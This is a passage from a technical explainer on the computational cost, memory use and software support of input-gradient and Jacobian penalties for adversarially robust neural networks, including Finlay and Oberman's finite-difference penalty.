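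The count is 5L − 2 only if a program computes the two weight gradients separately. The extra pass for the loss and the forward-backward pass for the penalty both run from output to input through the same transposed matrices and slopes. Both are linear in the vectors they carry, so a program can add the vectors at each layer and propagate the sum back once. Automatic differentiation does this when a single backward call starts from the total loss, which reduces the count to 4L − 1 for any penalty on a single gradient.

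Etmann's count leaves out the products that form the weight gradients. An ordinary training step needs one such product per layer, and a step with the penalty needs two, because each layer's weights occur twice in the double-length network (again assuming that the program adds the loss and penalty derivatives before multiplying). In a fully connected layer, each product takes as many multiplications as a forward operation. Including these products gives 149 operations for ordinary training of 50 layers and 299 with the penalty, so the ratio is still about two.

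Adversarial training with a single FGSM step takes almost the same number of operations. It needs 2L to find the perturbation and 2L − 1 to train on the perturbed input, which is again 4L − 1 in total. Including the weight gradients brings this to 249 for 50 layers. The operation count therefore gives little reason to avoid the second derivative, but it leaves out the time a processor spends moving data. It also leaves out memory use, which differs much more between the two methods.

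### Why memory use grows

In an ordinary step, memory use peaks around the end of the forward pass, when the software holds the activations of every layer. The backward pass then releases them layer by layer. It also computes the derivatives uⱼ and vⱼ, but can discard each one as soon as the layer below has used it.

With the penalty, the software must keep the activations and most of the new derivatives. A plain ReLU network normally stores one array per layer, the layer's output, and the recorded backward pass adds a second, vⱼ. With tanh, the software must also keep a third, uⱼ, for the term that contains σ″. The second backward pass needs some additional working space.

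An early convolutional layer with 64 channels of 112 × 112 values produces about 803,000 numbers per image. For a batch of 256 images in 32-bit precision, that layer takes 0.82 GB, or 1.6 GB once the software also keeps vⱼ. FGSM training avoids this increase because it can release everything from the attack's backward pass before it starts the weight update, so its peak memory is close to that of ordinary training.

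Some of the clearest measurements come from language models. *GradMem* (2026) describes a model that writes a text into a small memory by taking gradient steps while it is in use. Training the model requires differentiating through those steps, and therefore through the backward pass of attention. Attention is the operation in which a transformer compares every token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) with every other. At 1,024 tokens, peak memory was about 60 GB and the backward computation took about 1,000 milliseconds. A more efficient implementation reduced these to about 30 GB and 600 milliseconds.

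In *GradMem*, writing out the forward, backward and double-backward formulas by hand in ordinary PyTorch saved by far the most memory, but a fast forward computation followed by automatic differentiation took the least time. The plain implementation was the most practical choice for short sequences. The memory overhead of double backpropagation therefore depends on the implementation, and the same derivative can take twice as much memory in one program as in another.

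### Recomputing values instead of storing them

Software can save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, a technique known as checkpointing. In a 50-layer network, it might keep the activations of every seventh layer and recompute the rest one short stretch at a time, so it holds about 14 layers' worth of values instead of 50. This takes roughly one more forward pass, which adds 50 operations to the 99 of an ordinary step.

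Recomputing values to save memory is a less favourable trade in double backpropagation. Three later passes use the values zⱼ from the forward pass, and they don't all run in the same direction. A program that discards zⱼ must either recompute it for each pass or keep the recomputed copy, which gives up part of the memory saving. The same applies to the derivatives from the first backward pass, and recomputing them also requires rerunning part of that pass.

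FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of attention, recomputes the attention weights instead of storing them. For N tokens, each attention head (one of several parallel copies of the operation) forms an N × N matrix of scores S = QKᵀ/√d, where Q and K are matrices computed from the tokens and d is their width. Applying softmax to each row of S gives the weights P, and the output is O = PV for a third matrix V. FlashAttention keeps one normalising number per row and uses it to rebuild P in small tiles in the processor's fast on-chip memory.

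Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) explain in *FlashBoB* that FlashAttention covers only the forward pass and the first backward pass. They tested the alternative, ordinary automatic differentiation, on one attention layer the size of those in GPT-2 Small, with 12 heads and a batch of four. It ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens on a processor with 80 GB. This is plausible because storing one 8,192 × 8,192 array for every head and example takes 12.9 GB in total in 32-bit precision, and the second derivative involves at least seven such sets of arrays.

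Their own algorithm extends the tiling to the second derivative. The first backward pass computes

dSᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ(dPᵢⱼ − Dᵢ)

where dS and dP are the derivatives of the loss with respect to S and P, and Dᵢ is one number per row, the sum of PᵢⱼdPᵢⱼ over j. Differentiating this again introduces two more numbers per row, αᵢ and Eᵢ. Eᵢ depends on αᵢ, and the outputs depend on both, so a straightforward program would sweep over the matrix four times. But αᵢ enters in a very simple way:

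Eᵢ = Eᵢ° − αᵢDᵢ

The sum Eᵢ° doesn't involve αᵢ, so the program can accumulate both in the same sweep and apply the correction at the end of the row. Similar corrections work for the other row outputs, and a second sweep handles the columns.

With this method, the single layer ran on 262,144 tokens. In complete models, a step with second derivatives was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as with the quickest exact alternative that fitted in memory. When Givans and colleagues trained a language model with an optimiser that uses Hessian-vector products, time and peak memory both fell by a factor of 2.2. A comparison that isolated the effect of the new attention code gave a smaller improvement of 1.22 to 1.70 times. None of these tests used an input-gradient penalty, although such a penalty requires the same attention derivative.

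The size of these matrices is much less of a problem for image classifiers. A typical vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches, and the N × N weights for 12 heads take only 1.8 MB per image in each layer. For these models, the difficulty with fused attention is that the software may not implement its second derivative.

### When forward mode is cheaper

Pearlmutter's method of companions is a form of forward-mode differentiation and doesn't need to record the backward pass. If the vector in the Hessian-vector product is known in advance, the method takes 4L − 2 operations by Etmann's count, almost the same number as double backpropagation. It stores each activation and its companion, so a tanh network needs two arrays per layer instead of the three needed for double backpropagation. A ReLU network needs two with either method.

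For an input-gradient penalty, the vector is g, which the program must first compute with a forward and a backward pass, or 2L operations. Unless the program reuses values from those passes, the total is 6L − 2 operations, or 298 for 50 layers, compared with 199 for double backpropagation. Forward mode is therefore most attractive when the vector doesn't depend on the gradient, or when memory is scarcer than time.

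It still needs suitable code for every operation. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) uses a custom GPU program to take forward-mode derivatives through fused attention. If dots mark the companions, the rule is

Ȯ = PV̇ + (P ⊙ Ṡ)V − a ⊙ O

where aᵢ is the sum of PᵢⱼṠᵢⱼ over row i. The last term accounts for the softmax normaliser, and the program rebuilds P one tile at a time. One of the four outputs of the FlashBoB algorithm has exactly this form, with αᵢ in place of aᵢ, because the backward-backward pass performs the same arithmetic.

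Forward mode can save far more when a program needs many second derivatives at once. In *DOF*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied networks that solve partial differential equations, where the training loss contains a weighted sum of second derivatives with respect to the input. Their method carries each unit's value, its gradient and the required sum from input to output in one pass. On a fully connected network, it used 3,165 MB and took 107 milliseconds, compared with 10,421 MB and 197 milliseconds for a method that computed the Hessian. When the sum involved only a few directions, its time fell to 56 milliseconds.

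The comparison overstates forward mode's advantage for gradient penalties, since double backpropagation doesn't compute a Hessian either. The method of Li and colleagues also carries a full input gradient for every unit. An equation might have only a few dozen inputs, but for a single image with 150,528 inputs, these gradients would take up about 480 GB in the convolutional layer described above.

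### Operations without a second derivative

Automatic differentiation software has a backward rule for each operation it supports. Double backpropagation differentiates those rules, so every step in them needs a backward rule too. The rule for tanh meets this requirement because it multiplies the incoming gradient by 1 − tanh², and the software already has backward rules for multiplication and squaring.

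A fused kernel is a single GPU program that carries out several operations together. Automatic differentiation software treats it as one indivisible operation, and its backward rule is usually a second hand-written kernel. Double backpropagation has to differentiate that second kernel too, so it stops with an error unless someone has written a derivative for it.

PyTorch users met this problem when fused attention became the default. In an undated forum thread, *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, one user trains a transformer on a loss that contains the model's own derivative. The code worked in PyTorch 1.13.0 but failed in 2.1.0 (October 2023) because the backward kernel of the fused attention had no derivative. In another undated thread, *RuntimeError*, a user met the same failure with FlashAttention when trying to compute Hessian-vector products for a GPT model. The remedy in both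 threads was to write attention as plain matrix multiplications and a softmax, which restores the second derivative but loses the fused version's speed and memory savings, even in the first forward pass.

The gap in FlashAttention was still open in September 2026, when Givans and colleagues published their replacement. Other operations have been gaining support one at a time. On September 2, 2026, PyTorch (2026) added double-backward rules in version 2.14 for cdist and pdist, which compute distances between points. Gradient penalties through these functions had previously "failed outright". Earlier in 2026, a feature list for version 2.12, *Reminder — Calls for Features*, included double-backward support for redistributing arrays across several processors, which matters for models too large for one GPU.

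An upgrade can also remove support for the second backward pass. Until version 2.14, PyTorch used the plain implementation of attention for inputs with three dimensions instead of the usual four. It now uses the faster fused kernels for these inputs too. A gradient penalty that worked only because its attention layers received three-dimensional inputs could therefore fail after the upgrade, until the programmer explicitly requests the plain implementation.

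### Compiled graphs

Compilers speed up training by combining many small operations into a few large ones. To do this, PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, needs the backward pass in advance. A developer explains in *How does torch.compile work with autograd?* that the compiler traces the forward and backward passes as one graph, then splits it in two.

In a thread from June 2025 or earlier, *Torch.compile emits double backward error even when the corresponding function is disabled*, a user compiled only the forward pass and switched the compiler off for the function that took derivatives, but PyTorch still gave an error instead of computing the second derivative. A reply explained that compilation collapses the whole forward computation into a single node with a ready-made backward pass. The detailed record that ordinary PyTorch would use no longer exists, so a second backward pass has nothing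 to differentiate. Developers had earlier tried to add double-backward support but dropped it because it was difficult and not a high priority.

The restriction applies only to PyTorch's compiler. A reply in *Double backward in torch2.0?* shows a second derivative working normally in version 2.0.0 without compilation. A researcher who wants an exact gradient penalty can therefore train without the compiler, but the measured slowdown then includes the loss of compilation as well as the extra passes. Methods with a first-order training step can keep the compiler, an advantage that Etmann's count doesn't include.

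JAX differentiates a function as many times as needed and then compiles the result, so compilation doesn't prevent second derivatives. A hand-written kernel still needs a derivative rule, and that rule must itself be differentiable for double backpropagation to work.

### Mixed precision

Many training programs save time and memory by doing most of their arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and using 32-bit numbers where accuracy matters more. PyTorch's autocast feature chooses the precision for each operation. PyTorch's compiler has to fix that choice for the backward pass in advance, and *torch.compile has different autograd semantics* (2025, updated June 2, 2026) warns that a wrong assumption can silently produce incorrect results.

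By default, the compiler assumes that the backward pass runs under the same autocast setting as the forward pass, although PyTorch recommends running it outside autocast. The mismatch can also affect defences that avoid second derivatives. If a program runs the backward pass for an FGSM attack inside the autocast region and the backward pass for the weight update outside it, one of the two will violate the assumption.

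The penalty itself is vulnerable to rounding. The average L1 norm of 37 in the robust Swin transformer, spread evenly over the image's coordinates, is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per coordinate. Its square is 6 × 10⁻⁸, about the smallest positive number the standard 16-bit format can represent. At a norm of 11, the average for images that withstood the attack, the squared entries would round to zero. Converting the gradient to 32 bits before squaring it avoids this.

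Programs often keep small gradients from rounding to zero by multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass and dividing the weight gradients by it afterwards. The constant also multiplies the input gradient, so a program with a squared penalty must divide that gradient by the constant before squaring it. With a constant of 1,024, omitting this division makes the penalty about a million times too large.

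## Jacobian penalties and random projections

Drucker and LeCun's penalty on the input gradient Jᵀe fades as the error e shrinks during training. A penalty on the Jacobian J itself doesn't. The usual choice is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries:

‖J‖_F² = Σₖ ‖∇ₓfₖ‖²

Here f₁ to f_C are the network's outputs, one for each of C classes, and ∇ₓfₖ is the gradient of output k with respect to the input. Most of the work below uses the raw class scores, or logits, instead of the softmax probabilities.

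Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99%. With the cross-entropy loss, e has length at most 0.014, so the squared length of the input gradient is at most 1/5,000 of ‖J‖_F². The loss-gradient penalty therefore has almost no effect on this example, even if the scores are very sensitive to the input. A small Jacobian, however, guarantees a small input gradient for any label, because e is never longer than √2.

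### What the Frobenius norm measures

If independent noise with variance σ² is added to every input coordinate, the expected squared change in the outputs is σ²‖J‖_F², to first order. An attacker can change the outputs more than random noise does by choosing the direction that J stretches most. J stretches that direction by a factor equal to its spectral norm, which is never larger than its Frobenius norm, so a small Frobenius norm limits both kinds of change.

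This protection suits attacks of bounded Euclidean length. An L-infinity attack that moves each of 150,528 coordinates by ε has a Euclidean length of 388ε, so the guarantee is much weaker against it.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, connect the norm to the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary. To first order, the distance to the boundary between the correct class c and another class k is

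(f_c − fₖ) / ‖∇ₓf_c − ∇ₓfₖ‖₂

The squared length of a difference between two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths, and that sum is at most ‖J‖_F². The distance to the nearest boundary is therefore at least

m / (√2 ‖J‖_F)

where m is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. With a gap of 4 and a Frobenius norm of 2, for example, the boundary is at least 1.41 away.

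The bound depends on the gap m as well as the norm. Halving every score divides the penalty by four but doesn't move any decision boundary, and the bound stays the same because m also halves. Training therefore has to combine the penalty with a loss such as cross-entropy, which increases the gap. Multiplying the scores by a large constant can hide the loss gradient from an attack, but it also increases the Jacobian penalty, so the penalty doesn't encourage that form of gradient masking.

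An earlier bound avoids the first-order approximation. In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) consider the largest ball around a training example in which the classifier's decision stays the same. They prove that its radius is at least a score based on the output gap, divided by the largest spectral norm of J in the ball. They use this result to bound generalisation error, and that bound doesn't grow with the network's depth or width as long as the norm stays bounded. But a penalty at the training point controls J only there, and J may be much larger elsewhere in the ball.

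### One double backpropagation per class

A backward pass starts from a single number, so it yields one row of the Jacobian. The exact penalty needs all C rows, one per class, and training must differentiate each row with respect to the weights. The classes share one forward pass, but the other three passes of double backpropagation run once per class.

Etmann counts L + C(3L − 1) operations for the penalty alone in a network with L layers and C classes. For 50 layers and 1,000 classes, that is 149,050 operations, compared with 99 for a complete ordinary training step.

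A shortcut for ReLU-type networks reduces the count to 2L − 1 + 2CL, or 100,099, by saving work in the forward-backward pass. The term with σ″ vanishes in these networks, so the pass multiplies every class's vector by the same slopes and transposed weights. A program can therefore add the 1,000 vectors at the output layer and send their sum back once. One pass of 49 operations replaces 1,000 such passes, which removes almost a third of the total. Etmann's version also handles the classes one at a time and deletes intermediate values, so it needs no more memory than one conventional double backpropagation.

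The shortcut saves work when the penalty is on the softmax probabilities. A penalty on the logits of a ReLU network doesn't need the forward-backward pass anyway, which leaves L + 2CL = 100,050 operations. Tanh networks could also share the pass if the program summed the σ″ terms of all classes at each layer, because the rest of the calculation is still linear.

The exact penalty is still impractical for ImageNet, where it would take about as much computation as 1,000 ordinary steps. With ten classes and the same 50 layers, the shortcut takes 1,099 operations instead of 1,540, which is demanding but possible.

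The computation required limited the use of full Jacobian penalties. According to *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019), Gu and Rigazio proposed a full penalty against adversarial attacks in 2014 but penalised each layer's Jacobian separately to save computation. Sokolić and colleagues implemented the full version, then fell back on the layer-wise one for a task with many classes. The layer-wise penalty is stricter than necessary, since the product of the layers' Jacobians can be small even when some of them are large.

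### Results with the exact penalty

Jakubovitz and Giryes limited the extra computation by adding the penalty only in a second phase, after ordinary training had finished. On MNIST, this also gave slightly higher test accuracy than using the penalty from the start (98.44% instead of 98.35%).

They measured robustness mainly with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundaries as flat and moves towards the nearest one until the classification changes. The table gives the average length of DeepFool's perturbations as a percentage of the image vector's length.

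| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.4% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.0% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
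| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.3% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The Cross-Lipschitz penalty uses the differences between the gradients of every pair of outputs. In principle this is the better target, because a change that raises all the scores equally doesn't affect the decision, yet the Jacobian penalty still counts it. The Jacobian penalty nevertheless did better in these tests. Jakubovitz and Giryes also argue that it scales better, since 1,000 classes have 499,500 pairs. (The sum of the squared differences can in fact come from the 1,000 separate gradients and their total, so the number of pairs is less of an obstacle than it looks.)

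The Jacobian penalty also gave the highest accuracy under FGSM. Against JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels, the Jacobian penalty was best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the input-gradient penalty on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute this to the mismatch between a Euclidean penalty and an attack that limits the number of changed pixels.

These tests are weak by later standards. Adversarial training barely changed the DeepFool distance on CIFAR-10, so we can infer little from the comparison about training on strong PGD attacks. DeepFool follows gradients, so a larger average perturbation could be partly due to a less successful search.

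### Estimating the norm from one random direction

Hoffman and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of classes. Instead of differentiating every output, they differentiate one random combination of them:

1. Draw C numbers from a normal distribution and divide them by the length of the resulting vector, which gives a random unit vector v.
2. Multiply each output by its entry in v and add the results to get the single number v · f(x).
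3. Compute the gradient of this number with respect to the input, which is Jᵀv.
4. Square its length and multiply by C.

The estimate C‖Jᵀv‖² is correct on average. The squared entries of v always add up to 1 and no output is special, so each has an average of 1/C. The product of two different entries averages zero, because either is as likely to be positive as negative. The average of the matrix vvᵀ is thus the identity matrix divided by C, and

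C · E‖Jᵀv‖² = C · tr(Jᵀ E[vvᵀ] J) = tr(JᵀJ) = ‖J‖_F²

where E denotes the average over random vectors and tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The weight gradient is also unbiased, provided the program treats v as a constant. (The paper's formula for averaging several projections omits the factor C, but its algorithm includes it. Leaving it out only changes the strength of the penalty.)

Suppose a network has two outputs with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the squared norm of the Jacobian is 9 + 1 = 10. A single estimate is 2 × 9 = 18 if v points along the first output and 2 × 1 = 2 if it points along the second. Over all directions of v, the estimates average 10, with a standard deviation of 5.7.

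Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance, divided by the square of the true value, is at most

2(C − 1)/(C + 2)

This is 1.5 for 10 classes and 1.99 for 1,000, so the relative error for one image can exceed 100% but hardly grows with the number of classes. The error is largest when all the outputs' gradients lie along the same line. When the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, every projection direction gives the exact value.

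Averaging over a batch makes the noise manageable because each image gets its own random vector. With 100 images of similar sensitivity and 10 classes, the standard error of the batch average is at most about 12%. Three projections per image would reduce it to about 7% but require three times as many double backpropagations.

The bound applies to the penalty's value, but training uses its gradient. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared the exact penalty with estimates from one and three projections on MNIST, using batches of 100 and five runs per method. Test accuracy and the final Jacobian norm were almost identical across the three methods, which is good evidence that one projection is enough, at least for a small network.

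Varga and colleagues had already used the same projection in 2017, under the name SpectReg. They pointed out that the length of Jᵀv is a lower bound on the spectral norm of J. Hoffman and colleagues added the error analysis and robustness tests.

The method still needs double backpropagation, but once per projection instead of once per class. For a ReLU network with the penalty on its logits, a training step with one projection takes as many operations as a step with Drucker and LeCun's penalty. Hoffman and colleagues found that training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small network on MNIST, and up to about twice as long for ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10.

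### How robust the networks became

On the full MNIST training set, the penalty reduced the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. Weight decay reduced the norm only to 4.6. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network's norm fell from 115.1 to 4.0, but accuracy dropped from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout raised accuracy to 80.7% and the norm to 184.2, so better generalisation doesn't require a smaller Jacobian.

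Hoffman and colleagues then tested the networks with random noise, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for the smallest successful perturbation. Increasing the penalty could typically double the size of the perturbation needed to fool a network without much loss of clean accuracy. On MNIST, the penalty alone worked better than adversarial training against both PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

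That baseline was easy to beat because it trained on single-step FGSM perturbations of at most 0.01, about 2.6/255, while the PGD test allowed changes of up to 32/255. The CIFAR-10 results were less consistent. The penalty helped against noise and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the PGD results were mixed when Hoffman and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. They suspected that PGD overestimated the distance to the decision boundary.

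The Carlini-Wagner attack failed on some ResNet-18 images even at large distances. A large enough change can always turn one image into another, so the attack was probably poorly tuned. The work predates AutoAttack, and its robustness results are mainly of historical interest.

The ImageNet experiment shows that the estimator works with 1,000 classes. Hoffman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, once at each of three penalty strengths, and called the results preliminary. Robustness to both attacks improved, but there was no visible gain against random noise, even though the Frobenius norm directly measures the first-order response to noise. They guessed that the ordinary network already resisted noise well.

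### Random signs in a 2026 image generator

The same technique is useful outside adversarial defence. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) trains a generator that produces an image in one step instead of many. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones, and the generator learns to make this harder. A penalty on the discriminator's input gradient helps keep their training stable.

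ROAD's discriminator gives n scores for different parts and feature levels of an image. The common penalty, pooled R1, penalises the gradient of the average score, so it misses any sensitivity that cancels out. If two scores have gradients of (5, 0) and (−5, 0), their average has a gradient of zero and the penalty is zero, although both scores are highly sensitive. In general, pooled R1 controls only one of the n independent directions in the space of outputs.

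ROAD instead penalises ‖J‖_F²/n, the average squared length of the individual gradients. Computing this exactly would take n backward passes, so the method estimates it with P random probes. Each probe is a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix, so ‖Jᵀv‖² is an unbiased estimate of ‖J‖_F² without the factor C.

Random signs can be less noisy than random unit vectors. With the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1) from the earlier example, every choice of signs gives exactly 10. If the gradients are (3, 0) and (1, 0), the estimate is either 16 or 4, which averages 10. Li and colleagues show that the variance is zero whenever the gradients are perpendicular, even if their lengths differ. In the worst case, the variance is 2(1 − 1/n)/P times the square of the true value.

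The experiments use a single probe, which takes as many passes as pooled R1, and apply the penalty only on every 16th discriminator update, with 16 times the weight. In training that started from the image model SDXL, replacing pooled R1 with the Jacobian penalty improved FID from 12.08 to 11.03. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. An approximate R1 penalty that avoided double backpropagation had a worse FID of 14.49. The experiments assessed image quality and training stability but didn't test resistance to adversarial attacks.

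Each penalised update still requires a second backward pass through the whole discriminator. Most of the discriminator is a pretrained image encoder with fixed weights, but the input gradient has to pass through it, so the encoder's operations must also support double backpropagation.

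## Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty

A random projection reduces the Jacobian penalty to one double backpropagation per image. Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation by returning to a penalty on the loss gradient and estimating the gradient's size from two loss values. Their method moves each training image a short distance in the direction that increases its loss fastest, computes the loss there and penalises the increase. Training treats the original and moved images as fixed, so ordinary backward passes are enough to update the weights.

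### DataGrad and an earlier version

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, had already replaced the second derivative with a finite difference. Their method, DataGrad, uses the fact that Mᵀy is the rate at which the parameter gradient changes when the input moves in direction y. For the penalty λ‖g‖₁, y is the vector of gradient signs, and the penalty's part of the weight update is

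λMᵀy ≈ (λ/φ)[∇L(x + φy) − ∇L(x)]

where ∇L is the parameter gradient and φ is a small step. This takes two forward and two backward passes. Varga and colleagues point out that Ororbia and colleagues rediscovered the formula for double backpropagation but implemented only this approximation.

Adding the ordinary gradient gives the update (1 − λ/φ)∇L(x) + (λ/φ)∇L(x + φy), a weighted sum of the gradients for the clean image and its FGSM version. If λ equals φ, the clean image's gradient has zero weight and the method is plain FGSM training.

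Ororbia and colleagues tested DataGrad on MNIST with a network of three hidden layers, using one-step attacks, which are weak tests. An attack that changed each pixel by 0.1 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 10.8%, while the DataGrad network kept 83.7% against an attack made for it. With λ = 0.01, DataGrad's accuracy on perturbed images made for the undefended network rose from 55.2% at a step size φ of 0.01 to 85.8% at 0.05 and 94.3% at 0.1. A smaller step should approximate the derivative better, so the networks seem to have benefited from the more distant points themselves.

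The version with a squared L2 penalty stayed below 20% on the same perturbed images. It moves the input by a multiple of the gradient itself, so the step shrinks with the gradient.

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, compared losses instead of parameter gradients. They estimated the gradient norm by taking a step of 0.001 in the attack direction and dividing the rise in the loss by the step size. They penalised this estimate without squaring it.

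### The algorithm

Finlay and Oberman's algorithm processes each batch as follows:

1. Compute the loss L(x) and the input gradient g for each image.
2. Divide g by its Euclidean length to get the direction d, or set d to zero if g is zero.
3. Detach d, so that the software treats it as a constant.
4. Compute the loss at x + hd, where h is the step size.
5. Divide the rise in the loss by h to get the estimated slope D, and add λD² to the loss.
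6. Update the weights with an ordinary backward pass through both loss values.

The estimated slope is

D = [L(x + hd) − L(x)] / h

and it approaches ‖g‖₂ as h shrinks, because g · d = ‖g‖₂. (Finlay and Oberman put λ/2 in front of the squared norm in their formula but λ in their algorithm, so the same λ can stand for two different strengths.)

For L-infinity attacks, Finlay and Oberman replace d with sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input coordinates. This vector also has unit length, but the slope along it is ‖g‖₁/√N. The penalty is therefore ‖g‖₁²/N, where the L1 norm is the dual of the L-infinity norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so λ = 1 puts a weight of 1/3,072 on the squared L1 norm. A comparison with an exact penalty at the same λ is fair only if the exact penalty is also divided by N.

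Finlay and Oberman square the gradient norm because they replace the fixed limit on the attacker's perturbation with a penalty that grows with its size. Suppose the attacker's penalty for a perturbation v is ‖v‖²/(2δ), where δ is a constant. To first order, the attacker's net gain from a perturbation of size t is at most t‖g‖ − t²/(2δ), where ‖g‖ is the dual norm of the gradient. This bound is largest at t = δ‖g‖, where it equals (δ/2)‖g‖², which is a squared gradient penalty. This formulation allows attacks of any size, including those that a fixed limit would just exclude. If the curvature of the loss is at most C and δC < 1, the same argument gives an upper bound on the attacker's gain, with δ/(1 − δC) in place of δ.

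### Why detaching the direction loses nothing as h shrinks

The direction d depends on the weights because it is computed from the input gradient. Differentiating through d would require double backpropagation, so the algorithm detaches it. Detaching d doesn't change the weight update in the limit as h goes to zero.

In that limit D = g · d. Changing a weight wₖ changes this product in two ways:

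∂D/∂wₖ = (∂g/∂wₖ) · d + g · (∂d/∂wₖ)

Detaching removes the second term, which is zero. Since d always has length 1, a small change in the weights can only turn it, so the change in d is perpendicular to d and to g, which points the same way. For example, if g = (3, 4), then d = (0.6, 0.8), and d can only start to move along (−0.8, 0.6) or in the opposite direction. The dot product of g with (−0.8, 0.6) is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0.

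For half the squared slope, the remaining term gives MᵀD·d. Since D·d approaches g, the result is Mᵀg, the exact gradient of ½‖g‖². The direction d must be normalised because, with d = g, a change in the weights could also change the length of d.

For a finite step, detaching d omits part of ∂D/∂wₖ. The input gradient at x + hd is roughly g + hHd, where H is the input Hessian, and g contributes nothing for the reason above. The omitted part is therefore about h dᵀH(∂d/∂wₖ), which is proportional to the step size h. In the L-infinity version, the signs change only when an entry of g passes through zero.

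### The worked example with a finite step

The tanh network from the discussion of double backpropagation shows how close the estimate can be. It has a single input, so d is +1. The loss is 0.4271 at x = 1 and 0.4344 at x = 1.01. Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives 0.7283, compared with an exact gradient of 0.7269.

| Quantity | Exact | h = 0.01 | h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.7269 | 0.7283 | 0.7394 |
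| Half the squared slope | 0.2642 | 0.2652 | 0.2733 |
| Derivative with respect to w₁ | 1.4675 | 1.4672 | 1.4554 |
| Derivative with respect to w₂ | 0.5283 | 0.5304 | 0.5467 |

The derivative for w₁ comes from two ordinary parameter gradients, 1.4537 at x = 1 and 1.4739 at x = 1.01. Dividing their difference by h gives 2.0146, and multiplying that by the slope of 0.7283 gives 1.4672. The estimate is accurate to within 4% here even with h = 0.1, but this network is much smoother than an image classifier.

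### Choosing the step size

D has the same two sources of error as Pearlmutter's difference of gradients. Curvature adds about ½h dᵀHd to the slope, and dividing by h magnifies the rounding error in the losses. If the rounding error in the difference is r and the curvature along d is C, the total error is roughly r/h + hC/2, which is smallest at h = √(2r/C).

In the tanh example, C is 0.283. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near the loss are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart, which makes the best step size about 0.0005. In the standard 16-bit format, they are 0.00024 apart and the best step size is about 0.04. A real network also accumulates rounding errors in every layer.

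At low precision, rounding can even remove the step. With h = 0.01, the L-infinity version changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01/√3,072, or about 0.00018. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this change is so small that values above 0.5 round back to the original in the 16-bit format.

However, accuracy did not predict robustness well. In the 2021 journal version of their paper, Finlay and Oberman varied h on CIFAR-10, with λ = 1 and the L-infinity penalty. The table gives the percentage of images the network misclassified.

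| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% |
| Exact penalty | 12.62% | 33.95% | 80.37% |
| h = 0.0001 | 39.68% | 50.95% | 84.20% |
| h = 0.001 | 25.84% | 38.81% | 78.65% |
| h = 0.01 | 14.47% | 26.54% | 69.91% |
| h = 0.1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% |
| h = 1 | 5.51% | 45.93% | 83.86% |

The best step, h = 0.1, changes each pixel value by about 0.46/255, far less than the attacks do. The network trained with this step produced the paper's main CIFAR-10 result. The 2019 version gives the same result but states that h was 0.01 throughout, so anyone who follows it would probably get a much less robust network.

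If the finite difference were only an approximation, the results should approach those of the exact penalty as h falls. Clean error instead rose to 39.68%, three times that of the exact penalty. The weight update suggests a reason. For one image, it equals

(1 − a)∇L(x) + a∇L(x + hd), with a = 2λD/h

For λ = 1 and a slope of 0.3, a is 6 when h = 0.1 but 6,000 when h = 0.0001. At the smaller h, the update multiplies two almost identical gradients by about 6,000 and subtracts them, which magnifies any discrepancy between them by the same factor. Rounding causes discrepancies, and dropout would too if it switched off different units in the two forward passes.

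A very large step causes a different problem, because a network can have a steep rise in loss close to the image and still receive a small penalty, provided that the loss levels off before the end of the step. For example, if the loss rises by 0.5 over the step, the penalty D² is 25 for h = 0.1 but only 0.25 for h = 1.

Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, found a similar pattern for penalties on the parameter gradient, which aim to improve generalisation. Very small steps were numerically unstable, and fairly large ones (about 0.1) gave better test accuracy than double backpropagation. They explain that their finite difference averages the curvature along the step instead of measuring it at one point. Finlay and Oberman's D is likewise the average slope between x and x + hd. Although the two penalties have different purposes,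 the finite step changes what the network learns in both cases.

### Does the error term penalise curvature?

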